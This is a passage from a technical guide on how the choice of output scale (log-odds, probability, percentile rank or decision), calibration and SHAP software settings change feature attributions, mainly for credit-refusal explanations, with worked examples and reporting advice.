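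They also leave open which approved applicant to use as the reference. It could be an applicant with values near the best possible, one with median values, or the nearest point at which the lender would have approved the loan. The nearest point shows applicants how little they would have to change, but it differs from person to person and depends on an estimated boundary. Nair and colleagues don't discuss another advantage of the nearest point. If the reference is close to the applicant in every feature, all the coalition values usually fall on a short, almost straight piece of the probability curve, so log-odds and probability give nearly the same shares.

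Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of comparison group affects explanations. They simulated credit records, trained a boosted model and explained 400 refusals in each of five simulated datasets. They compared each declined applicant with 50 approved applicants from just below the cutoff, chosen either at random or because their records followed the most similar routes through the model's trees. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of the refusals.

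For the declined applicant with a recent serious delinquency described earlier, the attributions in log-odds were:

| Comparison group | Delinquency | Revolving credit | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random approved applicants | 1.87 | −0.07 | 1.76 |
| Most similar approved applicants | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.75 |

Other features account for the rest of each gap. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but the 32% is an average over ordinary refusals. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. When they replaced the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults and kept the comparison group fixed, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of refusals. All these attributions are in log-odds, so the experiment doesn't show how often a change of scale would alter the leading reason.

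The same paper gives a small example of why naming the scale is not enough: log-odds can be averaged directly or calculated from the average probability. Suppose a lender knows part of an applicant's record, and applicants with that partial record are equally likely to have log-odds of 0 or 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05.

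If the model is right, 74.1% of these applicants will default, so 1.05 is the evidence that the partial record provides. Average log-odds of 2 would correspond to a default rate of 88.1%, which is too high for this group. To measure evidence about default, Sudjianto and Burakov therefore average the probabilities first and convert the result to log-odds. To explain a refusal, they compute the log-odds gap to each approved applicant separately and average the attributions. They warn that the evidence a feature adds about default is not in itself a reason for the refusal, because the reason has to account for the score the lender used.

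US rules don't appear to settle which output scale to explain. Regulation B, which covers credit discrimination and notices of refusal, requires a lender's stated reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The requirement doesn't mention log-odds or probability. Telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score is not enough, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion *reg b adverse action*. Sudjianto and Burakov report that, under the official interpretations, acceptable ways to select reasons include comparing an applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Nair and colleagues likewise read the rules as requiring clear and well-supported explanations without prescribing a method.

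The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the rules on reasons for refusal.

For most refusals, a sensible default is to explain the difference in log-odds between the applicant and those who narrowly passed. These attributions don't jump when the cutoff moves, and in a traditional logistic scorecard they match the points lenders already use. But a lender that reports them should choose the comparison group before looking at the results, since that choice changed nearly a third of the leading reasons in the simulation.

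### Classifiers that are almost always certain

Log-odds are appealing when a model's probabilities cluster near 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tests whether log-odds give better explanations in practice. It examines language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. The earlier example, in which removing one of two redundant cues hardly changed the probability, describes this kind of model.

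The method is a standard option of the SHAP package. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model, deletes different sets of words, records the probability of the original answer each time and fits a weighted linear regression to these probabilities. The log-odds version converts each recorded probability to log-odds before the regression, so it needs no further runs of the model. It first moves probabilities below 0.0001 or above 0.9999 to those limits, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. The word rankings were identical for limits from 0.00001 to 0.001.

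One test case was a note about a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. A model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. Both scales put the same five words on top, but in different orders:

| Word | Attribution in probability | Attribution in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| slurred | 0.154 | 1.071 |
| ambulance | 0.146 | 0.888 |
| sudden | 0.128 | 1.013 |
| emergency | 0.124 | 0.834 |
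| droop | 0.105 | 1.091 |

The log-odds order looks better to a doctor because it puts the three signs of a stroke first. Some of the difference may be noise, because the regression used 512 sampled sets of words. In a separate check on another model, log-odds rankings from 512 sets had a correlation of 0.86 with rankings from 1,024.

Across 100 inputs and six models, neither probability nor log-odds was clearly the better scale for computing attributions. The test removed the highest-ranked words and measured how far the model's output fell. Probability attributions did slightly better when the fall was measured in probability, and log-odds attributions did about 1% better when it was measured in log-odds. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would expect if attributions work best for the scale they were computed on.

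Clearer differences came from planted rules, such as an instruction to classify a note as urgent if it contains either of two code words. Both scales found the individual code words about equally well, with a precision of at least 0.97 when either word was enough. The scales differed when the task was to identify the pair of words and tell whether the rule was "either" or "both":

| Planted rule | Success in probability | Success in log-odds |
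|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 91.1% |

With an "either" rule, one code word already brings the probability close to 1, so adding the second barely changes the probability. With a "both" rule, most incomplete notes have probabilities near 0, where log-odds magnify trivial differences. Going from 0.0005 to 0.005 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than going from 0.5 to 0.9.

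This would leave analysts having to know the rule before choosing the scale. The paper offers a way out that needs only four runs of the model for a pair of words a and b:

v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅)

A negative result indicates redundant words, and a positive result indicates words that work together. The sign was right in at least 98% of cases on either scale, but the planted rules had very large effects. When effects are moderate, the sign can depend on the scale. In a logistic regression, for example, the result is always zero in log-odds but usually nonzero in probability.

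### Calibration moves the scale

A model's probabilities often need correcting before anyone relies on them. This correction, called calibration, makes forecasts match outcomes, so that about 20% of borrowers given a 20% chance of default do default. Calibration usually happens after training, in separate software, and the person explaining the model may not know that it has rescaled the output.

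Two common calibration methods change the log-odds linearly. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant T, which for two classes divides the log-odds by T. Log-odds attributions with a fixed baseline therefore keep their order and relative sizes.

Temperature scaling can, however, change the ranking of probability attributions. In the logistic regression with effects of 2.1, −2 and −2 and baseline log-odds of 0, the probability attributions were 0.303, −0.336 and −0.336, so feature 1 ranked last by absolute value. A temperature of 3 shrinks the effects to 0.7, −0.667 and −0.667 and the probability attributions to 0.158, −0.156 and −0.156, so feature 1 now ranks first.

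Adding a constant can have the same effect. Lenders may train a model on equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, as in the 10,000-record dataset that Sudjianto and Burakov use, and then correct for the real default rate. If the baseline case should have a probability of 5% instead of 50%, the correction subtracts 2.94 from every case's log-odds. The log-odds effects of 2.1, −2 and −2 don't change, but the probability attributions become 0.102, −0.072 and −0.072. Feature 1 again comes first.

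Even log-odds attributions can change indirectly. Sudjianto and Burakov define their comparison group as approved applicants within a fixed distance of the cutoff in calibrated log-odds. Stretching the scale leaves fewer applicants within that distance, which changes the comparison group and therefore the attributions.

With three or more classes, a class's probability after temperature scaling depends not only on its original probability but also on how the rest is divided among the other classes. Suppose a network gives a class a probability of 0.5 in two cases. In the first, one other class has the remaining 0.5, and in the second, two other classes have 0.25 each. A temperature of 2 leaves the first probability at 0.5 but lowers the second to 0.414. Temperature scaling divides each raw score by a constant, so attributions for raw scores, or for the difference between two of them, keep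 their order, but attributions for the class's log-odds may change order.

Isotonic calibration fits a non-decreasing step function, so all scores on the same step get the same calibrated probability. Suppose one step assigns a default probability of 10% to all log-odds between −3.5 and −1.5. An applicant with full utilisation and no missed payments has log-odds of −2, compared with −3 for the baseline, but both get a calibrated probability of 10%, so utilisation gets an attribution of zero. This is correct for the calibrated output, but it would mislead a reader who thinks the chart describes the underlying model.

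#### A correction that depends on how much is missing

Calibrating a model on ordinary records doesn't calibrate it on the artificial ones that attribution methods create by replacing features. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that ordinary temperature scaling could worsen calibration on these artificial records. For an image classifier with pixels replaced by zeros, it raised the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306, where zero is perfect.

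Their alternative, ReCalX, varies the temperature with the share of features that the attribution method has replaced. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) gives the algorithm for an earlier version, which divides the possible shares into ten equal ranges. For each range, it replaces random features in a set of validation examples and chooses the temperature that gives the correct answers the highest average log-probability. The attribution method then applies the matching temperature to each coalition. In the image experiment above, this cut the largest calibration error to 0.008.

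ReCalX isn't a single increasing transformation, because the same raw output gives different results for coalitions of different sizes. This has an odd consequence. Suppose a model has two features but uses only x, which raises the log-odds from 0 to 3. Let the temperature be 1 when both features keep their values, 2 when one is replaced and 3 when both are. The corrected coalition values are:

| Features kept | Raw log-odds | Corrected probability |
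|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| x | 3 | 0.818 |
| the unused feature | 0 | 0.500 |
| both | 3 | 0.953 |

The Shapley values are 0.385 for x and 0.068 for the feature that the model ignores. The ignored feature gets a nonzero value because keeping it lowers the temperature, even though it changes nothing in the model. With two classes and a single baseline, a feature still gets a larger attribution than another if it gives a higher output alongside every set of other features, because each comparison is between two coalitions of the same size, which have the same temperature.

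Decker and colleagues show that calibration error directly reduces the measured value of a set of features to a model's overall performance. Their guarantee for individual predictions is much weaker. At 95% confidence, its upper bound on the average squared error of an attribution is at least 4.9, but squared errors in Shapley values for a probability can't exceed 4 anyway.

The case for ReCalX therefore rests on the experiments, which are encouraging. On an electricity price dataset, retraining without the three features that ReCalX ranked highest raised the model's loss by 33%, while retraining without the uncorrected model's top three raised it by 24%. With ReCalX, attributions for image classifiers also changed less when the input changed slightly. These results support using ReCalX to find features that carry information about the outcome. But ReCalX doesn't describe the deployed model's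 own outputs, so a lender that refuses people on the basis of uncorrected scores should explain those scores.

### What the software explained

The scale of an attribution often depends on a default setting. By default, SHAP's TreeExplainer gives log-odds attributions for boosted trees from XGBoost or LightGBM and probability attributions for random forests from scikit-learn. A team that replaces its random forest with XGBoost therefore changes the scale of its charts, even if its plotting code stays the same.

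The data platform DataRobot chooses the explainer automatically. According to DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, tree and deep-learning models normally get explainers that work in margin units, before the conversion to a probability. If a model includes a step that these explainers can't handle, the platform uses a general-purpose explainer that works in the units of the final prediction. So two models on the same leaderboard can have attributions on different scales.

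Some options change the attributions themselves:

| Setting | What the attributions add up to |
|---|---|
| TreeExplainer, XGBoost classifier, default | Difference from the average log-odds |
| TreeExplainer, `model_output="probability"` | Difference from the average probability |
| KernelExplainer, probability function, default | Difference from the average probability |
| KernelExplainer, probability function, `link="logit"` | Difference from the log-odds of the average probability |

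TreeExplainer's probability option works only with background data. Without it, the explainer defaults to using the number of training cases that went down each branch. Switching from the default to probability may therefore change the reference population as well as the scale. Computing both versions with the same background data shows the effect of the scale alone.

According to SHAP's documentation, the `link="logit"` setting takes averages in probability and gives explanations in log-odds. With background data, the scale used for averaging accounts for the difference between 2 and 1.05 in the example from Sudjianto and Burakov. The setting can therefore change more than the units, although Seldon's *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models*, a guide to the Alibi library, describes it as a way to get the base value into the correct units.

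The difference can reverse the ranking of features. In SHAP's squashing example, using the average log-odds of 500 background rows gave attributions of −0.506 for A and −6.0 for B. Applying the logit link to the average probabilities of the same rows gives −0.466 for A and −0.110 for B. Both results are in log-odds and explain the same case, but B's attribution is larger in magnitude in the first and A's is larger in the second. The two calculations agree when there is a single baseline, because there is nothing to average.

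Other options only relabel an axis. SHAP's force plot, which lays the attributions end to end, has its own `link="logit"` setting that replaces the log-odds on the tick marks with probabilities. The lengths of the bars stay in log-odds. If you read probability contributions off the new labels, they depend on the order of the bars. In the credit example, missed payments seem to add 0.330 and utilisation 0.354 if the bar for missed payments comes first. If utilisation comes first, missed payments seem to add 0.549 and utilisation 0.135. The Shapley values for probability are 0.417 for missed payments and 0.267 for utilisation.

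The name a tool gives an output is not a reliable guide to its scale. Code published by the software company TruEra can explain the same model's output as log-odds, a probability or a decision at a cutoff of 0.5, but it calls the probabilities "probits", which normally means a different scale. The code's approach is still sound, because it wraps the model in a short function that returns exactly the output to explain and passes that function to the explainer. Recording the settings with the results also helps. In Alibi, the explanation object stores the link function, as an example in Seldon's *KernelSHAP* shows.

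### The sum test

Because of completeness, a case's attributions plus the reference value equal the output the software explained. In the credit example, the sum is −3 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 1. The model gives this applicant a probability of 0.731, which is 1 in log-odds, so the attributions are in log-odds.

The steps for a two-class model are short:

1. Take several cases with very different predictions, and make sure that the attributions and predictions refer to the same cases in the same order.
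2. Add each case's attributions to the reference value that the explainer returned.
3. Compare the totals with the model's probabilities and with their log-odds.
4. Compare the reference value with the average probability, the average log-odds and the log-odds of the average probability over the background data.

Several cases are necessary because a single one can mislead. For example, at a probability of about 0.659, the log-odds are also about 0.659, so both comparisons in step 3 would succeed. The last step distinguishes the two kinds of log-odds attribution. In the squashing example, the totals for both kinds match the explained log-odds of 0, but the reference value is 6.51 for averaged log-odds and 0.575 for averaged probabilities.

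DataRobot's description needs this check. According to it, attributions in margin units add up to the log-odds of the prediction minus the log-odds of the average training prediction. But if the explainer averages log-odds, as TreeExplainer does, the amount subtracted should be the average log-odds. With two background cases at log-odds of 0 and 4, the formula would be off by 0.95.

A test can fail even when the scale is right. DataRobot adds offsets to the model's output before the conversion, multiplies in exposures afterwards, and can limit the final prediction. None of these adjustments gets an attribution, so an analyst has to apply them to the total before comparing it with the prediction. Calibration outside the explained model causes a similar mismatch. SHAP has a built-in check of the sum, but it runs only when the explainer works with the margin, so people who ask for probabilities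 must check it themselves.

### Log-odds attributions in probability clothing

Passing the sum test doesn't prove that attributions are Shapley values for the output in question. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module*, part of a Python library for explaining models, has a "probability" option that approximately scales log-odds values to probabilities. A common way to do such a conversion is to multiply every log-odds attribution by the same factor:

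factor = (explained probability − reference probability) / (sum of the log-odds attributions)

The new attributions add up to the change in probability by construction. If the factor is positive, they also keep the order and relative sizes of the log-odds attributions, which Shapley values for probability may not do.

For the logistic regression with effects of 2.1, −2 and −2, the probability falls by 0.370 and the log-odds fall by 1.9, so the factor is 0.195:

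| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds Shapley values | 2.1 | −2 | −2 |
| Proportional conversion | 0.409 | −0.389 | −0.389 |
| Probability Shapley values | 0.303 | −0.336 | −0.336 |

Both lower rows add up to −0.370, apart from rounding, but the feature with the largest effect differs between them. The converted numbers are meaningful here because they equal the integrated gradients for probability calculated earlier. However, they are not the Shapley values that readers would expect from the label on a SHAP chart.

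With background data, the conversion can fail badly. In the squashing example, the conversion factor is about 0.0215. The converted attributions are −0.011 for A and −0.129 for B, but the Shapley values for probability were −0.113 and −0.027.

The factor can be negative. If the background cases have log-odds of 0 and 4, a case being explained with log-odds of 1.5 is 0.5 below the average log-odds, but its probability of 0.818 is 0.077 above the average probability of 0.741. Dividing 0.077 by −0.5 gives a factor of −0.15, which reverses the sign of every attribution. Converting the average log-odds to a probability gives 0.881, and using that as the reference keeps the factor positive, but it is not the average probability of the background cases.

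An analyst who has only the log-odds attributions should leave them in log-odds and say so. To get Shapley values for probability, the analyst has to rerun the explainer on the model's probabilities, with the same cases and background data.

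## Checking an attribution and reporting the result

Running an explainer once on each scale can show that two features changed places but not why, because the second run may also have used different background rows, different sampled coalitions or a newer version of the model. To isolate the effect of the scale, an analyst has to keep all of these the same and change only the units of the output.

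### Fix everything except the scale

The first step is to list the output scales before calculating anything. The main scale depends on how the explanation will be used, and the alternatives are other scales a reader could reasonably have expected. A lender might choose log-odds as the main scale, with probability, percentile rank and the yes-or-no decision as alternatives. The list should also state the decision cutoff, the reference population for the percentile and the rule for ranking ties.

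The next thing to check is the model, because retraining can change the order of features far more than sampling does. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares the two effects for 435 pairs of features. Across 20 retrained neural networks, 87% of the pairs had an unstable order. When only KernelSHAP's sampling varied, 11% were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200.

Updating the software that runs a model can also change the output that an attribution explains, even if the model stays the same. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found that Ollama, a program for running language models, had changed the formula behind its "confidence" field between two versions. For the probabilities 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives a confidence of 0.632 and the new one gives 0.844.

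Finally, the analyst keeps the explained case, the background rows, the sampled coalitions and the random seed. The seed alone may not be enough to reproduce the attribution. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that KernelSHAP's seed for sampling coalitions had no effect when the software used only some of the possible coalitions.

### Save every output

The analyst stores the model's output for each coalition and each background row. One average per coalition is not enough, because the log-odds of an average probability can differ from the average log-odds, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out. To change the scale, the analyst converts every stored output, averages the converted outputs over the background rows, and recomputes the Shapley values. If the software sampled the coalitions, this last step requires refitting KernelSHAP's regression.

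All of this can be done without running the model again, which can save a lot of time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit records, using 100 background rows and up to 1,024 coalitions for each record. Repeating that run for each of four scales would take about four days. Storing the outputs from one run instead would take just under 4 gigabytes, for about 920 million numbers at four bytes each.

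The analyst should save log-odds rather than probabilities, because a probability rounded to 1 can't be converted back to log-odds. With three or more classes, the analyst should save the raw score of every class, since each probability depends on all of them. Fast algorithms for decision trees don't produce a list of coalition outputs. For those models, the analyst can use the software's log-odds and probability options with the same background data, and run a sample of coalitions through the model for the other scales.

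### A case with sixteen outputs

A small invented credit model shows the whole procedure. The log-odds of default are

f = −8 + 4 × utilisation + missed payments + history score

where utilisation runs from 0 to 1 and the history score from 0 for a long credit history to 3 for a very short one. The explained applicant has full utilisation, two missed payments and a history score of 2, which gives log-odds of 0. There are only two background rows. The first has no utilisation, one missed payment and a history score of 0. The second has full utilisation, no missed payments and a history score of 3.

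These are the saved outputs, in log-odds:

| Features at the applicant's values | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| none | −7 | −1 |
| history | −5 | −2 |
| missed payments | −6 | 1 |
| missed payments and history | −4 | 0 |
| utilisation | −3 | −1 |
| utilisation and history | −1 | −2 |
| utilisation and missed payments | −2 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

To get probability attributions, the analyst converts the sixteen numbers one by one before averaging over the two rows.

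The percentile ranks come from an invented population in which most applicants are low risks, and the lender declines anyone above log-odds of −0.5. The results on the four scales are below, with each feature's share of the total absolute attribution in brackets:

| Output scale | Utilisation | Missed payments | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.00 (50%) | 1.50 (38%) | 0.50 (13%) |
| Probability | 0.120 (31%) | 0.256 (66%) | −0.011 (3%) |
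| Percentile rank | 0.331 (66%) | 0.093 (18%) | 0.081 (16%) |
| Decision | 0.167 (17%) | 0.667 (67%) | 0.167 (17%) |

Utilisation comes first in log-odds and percentile rank, while missed payments come first in probability and for the decision. The sign of the history score's attribution also depends on the scale. All four rows pass the sum test, so none of the differences comes from a mislabelled output.

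### Compare the orders and the shares

No single number describes how much two attributions differ. The usual measures give these results for the example, using absolute order:

| Measure | Log-odds and probability | Log-odds and percentile rank | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature | different | same | Everything below first place, and the size of the lead |
| Overlap of the top two | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | The order within the top two |
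| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 1 | Where in the list a swap happens, and how close the features were |
| Sign changes | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Whether the feature matters much on either scale |
| Largest change in share | 29 points | 19 points | Changes of sign |

The overlap of the top two features is complete in both comparisons, even though the leading feature changes in one of them. With more features, rank correlation can be almost as insensitive to such a change. In a list of ten, swapping the first two features leaves Spearman's correlation at 0.988, the same as swapping the last two. Conversely, if most features have attributions close to zero, their order is largely noise, which can lower the correlation even when the leading features haven't moved. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* computes the correlation over all features, so its measure is subject to both problems.

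Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) built a similar set of measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based on practitioners' descriptions of disagreement. The strictest, signed rank agreement, counts a feature as agreeing only if it has the same position and sign in both explanations. By this measure, log-odds and probability agree on none of the three features in the example, while log-odds and percentile rank agree on all three.

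Two sets of attributions can agree perfectly in signed rank and still differ greatly in the features' relative sizes. Here, missed payments account for 38% of the total absolute attribution when the output is in log-odds, but 18% when it is a percentile rank. This matters to a reader who wants to know whether missed payments were nearly as important as utilisation, but not to one who only wants the top reason.

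The analyst should compare shares rather than raw attributions, because an attribution of 1.5 in log-odds can't be compared in size with one of 0.256 in probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports average attributions of 0.030 in probability and 0.183 in log-odds for the same kind of clinically relevant words, and warns that the two magnitudes aren't comparable. The larger number doesn't mean that those words were six times as important under the log-odds method.

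Across many cases, the percentage in which the top feature changed is a better summary to report than the average correlation, because an average of 0.95 could mean a trivial change in every case or a complete reversal in a few.

### Measure the noise

A difference between scales is worth explaining only if it is larger than the difference between two runs on the same scale. Patel's (2026) experiment in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* is a useful guide to this comparison, although it changed an input instead of the output scale. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then kept the forest the same and replaced each person's age with a representative age for a wider range. To measure the noise, Patel ran KernelSHAP three times on 120 people with their original ages and recorded how much age's attribution changed between runs.

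Grouping the ages changed the attribution by 2.4 to 59 times as much as a typical rerun did, depending on the grouping, but barely changed the order of the features. The median rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.979 for every grouping, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete. Someone who compared only the ranks would have missed the effect. These figures don't predict the effect of changing the output scale, but rescaling can also change the sizes of attributions without changing their order, as the log-odds and percentile results in the credit example show.

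Patel also compared each grouping with the original ages using the same random draws. An analyst comparing two output scales should likewise compute both sets of attributions from the same saved outputs. Much of the sampling error then affects both sets, so the comparison can detect smaller changes than one between independent runs. Measuring the noise still requires new draws. A change smaller than the noise may therefore be real, but a reader who saw only one run on each scale couldn't tell.

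Hwang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in repeated runs of SHAP, where small changes in the attributions often altered the ranking. They explained probabilities from a fixed model five times, each time with a fresh background set of 100 rows, and compared every pair of runs. These are the results for KernelSHAP with randomly drawn rows and a neural network called FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | People explained | Different top feature | Different top three |
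|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

The ordinary distance between the attributions almost never exceeded the paper's reference level. That level came from randomly generated attributions, so a distance below it doesn't mean the attributions agree.

This table gives a rough baseline for comparing scales. In one of Kumar and Chandran's simulations, switching from log-odds to probability changed the top feature in 3.53% of cases. If an analyst found the same percentage in a single run of KernelSHAP on a dataset like any of these three, rerunning it without changing the scale could change the top feature more often than that. The rates vary so widely that each dataset and model needs its own measurement.

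Using more background rows makes runs agree more often. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Replacing the background data with cluster centres also makes runs agree, but their top three may differ from the one the full background data gives. For a decision tree trained on the same data, it differed in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, compared with 6% with random rows.

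A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Across five runs, no feature appeared in the top three more than three times, and credit history ranked from third to eleventh.

In the invented credit example, the software can use all eight coalitions, so the only noise comes from the choice of background rows. Suppose the two rows represent equally common kinds of applicant, and the software draws its background rows at random. In log-odds, utilisation loses its lead over missed payments if the second kind makes up 60% or more of the draw. This happens in about a quarter of draws of 20 rows, but only 3% of draws of 100. In probability, missed payments lose their lead only if the second kind makes up less than about 26%, which happens in 2% of draws of 20 rows and practically never with 100. With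 100 rows, the reversal between the two scales is therefore very unlikely to result from the random choice of background rows.

### Test whether the ranking is reliable

Instead of repeating runs to see how often a ranking changes, one can use a statistical test to see which positions the existing samples support. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) uses the estimated attributions and their variances to test whether the first feature ranks above all the others. If it passes, the second feature is tested against those below it, and so on until one fails. The ranks that pass are all correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate chosen in advance. A separate test checks whether the top k features are the right ones, regardless of their order.

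The test often confirms few ranks or none. On German Credit, at a 5% error rate, more than a quarter of the cases had not even their top feature confirmed. At a 20% error rate, the median case had two confirmed ranks.

If two features are too close to separate, the approximate number of samples needed for each is

n = ( z / (φᵢ − φⱼ) )² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)

where φᵢ and φⱼ are the estimated attributions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the standard deviations of the individual samples, and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.1. A gap of 0.02 between the attributions then requires about 190 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 770. At some point it makes more sense to report a tie than to keep sampling.

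The analyst confirms a reversal between two scales by testing the order on each scale separately. If both orders pass, sampling error is an unlikely explanation. If only one passes, the features may be nearly tied on the other scale. The test assumes roughly normal estimates and accounts only for the randomness included in the measured variances. For example, if every sample uses the same 100 background rows, the test doesn't measure how the result would change with a different 100.

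### Sweep the thresholds

To find which outputs cause the reversal, the analyst next replaces each saved output with 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The analyst then computes the threshold attributions from these values and repeats the process at other thresholds.

The credit example has eight ranges of thresholds:

| Log-odds range | Utilisation | Missed payments | History | Weight in log-odds | Weight in probability | Weight in percentile rank |
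|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| −6 to −5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| −5 to −4 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| −4 to −3 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| −3 to −2 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.15 |
| −2 to −1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.08 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.04 |
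| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.250 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.02 |

As in the earlier examples, the weighted attributions add up to each scale's results, apart from rounding. On the probability scale, for instance, the attribution to missed payments is 0.256, and 0.154 of that comes from the range from −1 to 0.

Utilisation has the largest attribution at log-odds between −6 and −2, and missed payments have the largest above −1, a default probability of 27%. The range above −1 has 63% of the total weight when the output is measured in probability, but only 25% in log-odds and 6% in percentile rank. The range from −6 to −2 has 16% of the weight in probability, 50% in log-odds and 81% in percentile rank.

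The attribution for the decision depends only on how much each feature contributes at the cutoff. With the cutoff at −0.5, missed payments rank first. If the lender moved it to −2.5, utilisation would rank first, and at −1.5 the two would tie.

The table also shows why the sign changes. History has a negative attribution only for thresholds between 0 and 1. The applicant's log-odds are 0, but replacing the second row's missed payments with the applicant's raises that row's log-odds to 1, and then substituting the applicant's better history score lowers them to 0. On the probability scale, this range gets about a third of the weight, which is enough to make history's total attribution negative.

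A real model may have thousands of different outputs, so the analyst can sort the saved outputs, take about a hundred evenly spaced through the list as thresholds, and add more wherever two important features swap places. The decision cutoff should be among them, since a swap in a narrow range around it would affect the decision even if it hardly mattered on the other scales. With so many thresholds, some features will swap by chance. A swap is worth explaining if it appears near the same threshold in repeated runs.

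### What to do with each outcome

If the leading features have the same order on all the listed scales, the analyst can report the main scale and say which others gave the same order. This isn't enough to claim that the order is the same on every increasing scale. That claim needs an exact threshold test, or at least a sweep that finds no swaps and a warning that the sweep used only a sample.

If only nearly tied features changed places, the report should present them as a group. Features can count as nearly tied if the gap between them is no larger than the variation between runs, or if it is below a minimum share of the total that the analyst set beforehand. "Income and account age contributed about equally" is more accurate than a ranking that depends on the scale. Hwang and colleagues suggest listing a feature's median attribution, its lowest and highest rank over five runs, and how often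 it made the top three. They call a feature part of the stable core if it made the top three in at least four of the five runs, but they offer this cutoff as an illustration, not a tested standard.

If the top feature changed between scales and the noise is too small to explain it, the leading reason still comes from the main scale, because the analyst chose that scale for the intended use. The report should also give the feature order from the other scale and state which range of outputs causes the difference. Averaging the two orders or omitting the less convenient one would hide the fact that the order depends on the scale.

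A reversal at the top is also a good reason to check whether the background data suit the question. Suppose the lender in the example wants to explain the refusal. The second background applicant, with log-odds of −1, narrowly passed, but the first, with log-odds of −7, was nowhere near the cutoff. Using only the second applicant as the baseline gives these results:

| Output scale | Utilisation | Missed payments | History |
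|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.421 | −0.190 |
| Percentile rank | 0 | 0.090 | −0.050 |
| Decision | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Missed payments now rank first on all four scales, and the threshold attributions show that no strictly increasing scale could change that. Both applicants have full utilisation, so utilisation can't explain why the lender approved one and declined the other. The earlier reversal came from combining this comparison with one against a very safe applicant. The new baseline is justified because a refusal should be explained by comparison with people who narrowly passed. Making the scales agree would not be a good enough reason to choose it, because that would be another way of choosing the result.

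### What to disclose

A disclosure needs to tell the reader which output the attributions divide, on what scale, relative to whom, and which features would move on another reasonable scale. For the original comparison with both background applicants, it could read:

> These Shapley values divide the log-odds of default from version 3 of the credit model, before calibration. The reference value is −4, the average log-odds of two background applicants. Utilisation ranks first (+2.0), followed by missed payments (+1.5) and credit history (+0.5). Utilisation also ranks first when the output is the applicant's percentile among this year's applicants. Missed payments rank first when the output is the probability of default or the decision at the current cutoff. Credit history slightly lowers the probability of default. The order of the first two features depends on how much weight the scale gives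 to default probabilities above 27%.

If the software sampled coalitions or background rows, the disclosure should also include the number of each and how often the top feature changed between runs. A customer who is refused doesn't need all of this, but the model's records should include it so that a reviewer can compare it with the reasons in the refusal letter.

### Common errors

- Some analysts average attributions across scales to avoid choosing one. In the example, the average for utilisation would be (2.00 + 0.120)/2 = 1.06. By linearity, this is the Shapley value of an output made of half the log-odds plus half the probability. That output increases with risk, so the calculation is valid, but nobody has a reason to care about it. Log-odds also dominate the result because their numbers are larger.

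- Another error is choosing the scale after seeing the results. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, demonstrate the same problem with the representation of an input. For one person in a census dataset, age ranked first when the explanation used exact ages. After they grouped ages into 12 ranges, it ranked fifth, although the model hadn't changed. A company worried about accusations of age discrimination could simply publish the second explanation. Recording the main scale in advance makes this kind of selection easier to detect.

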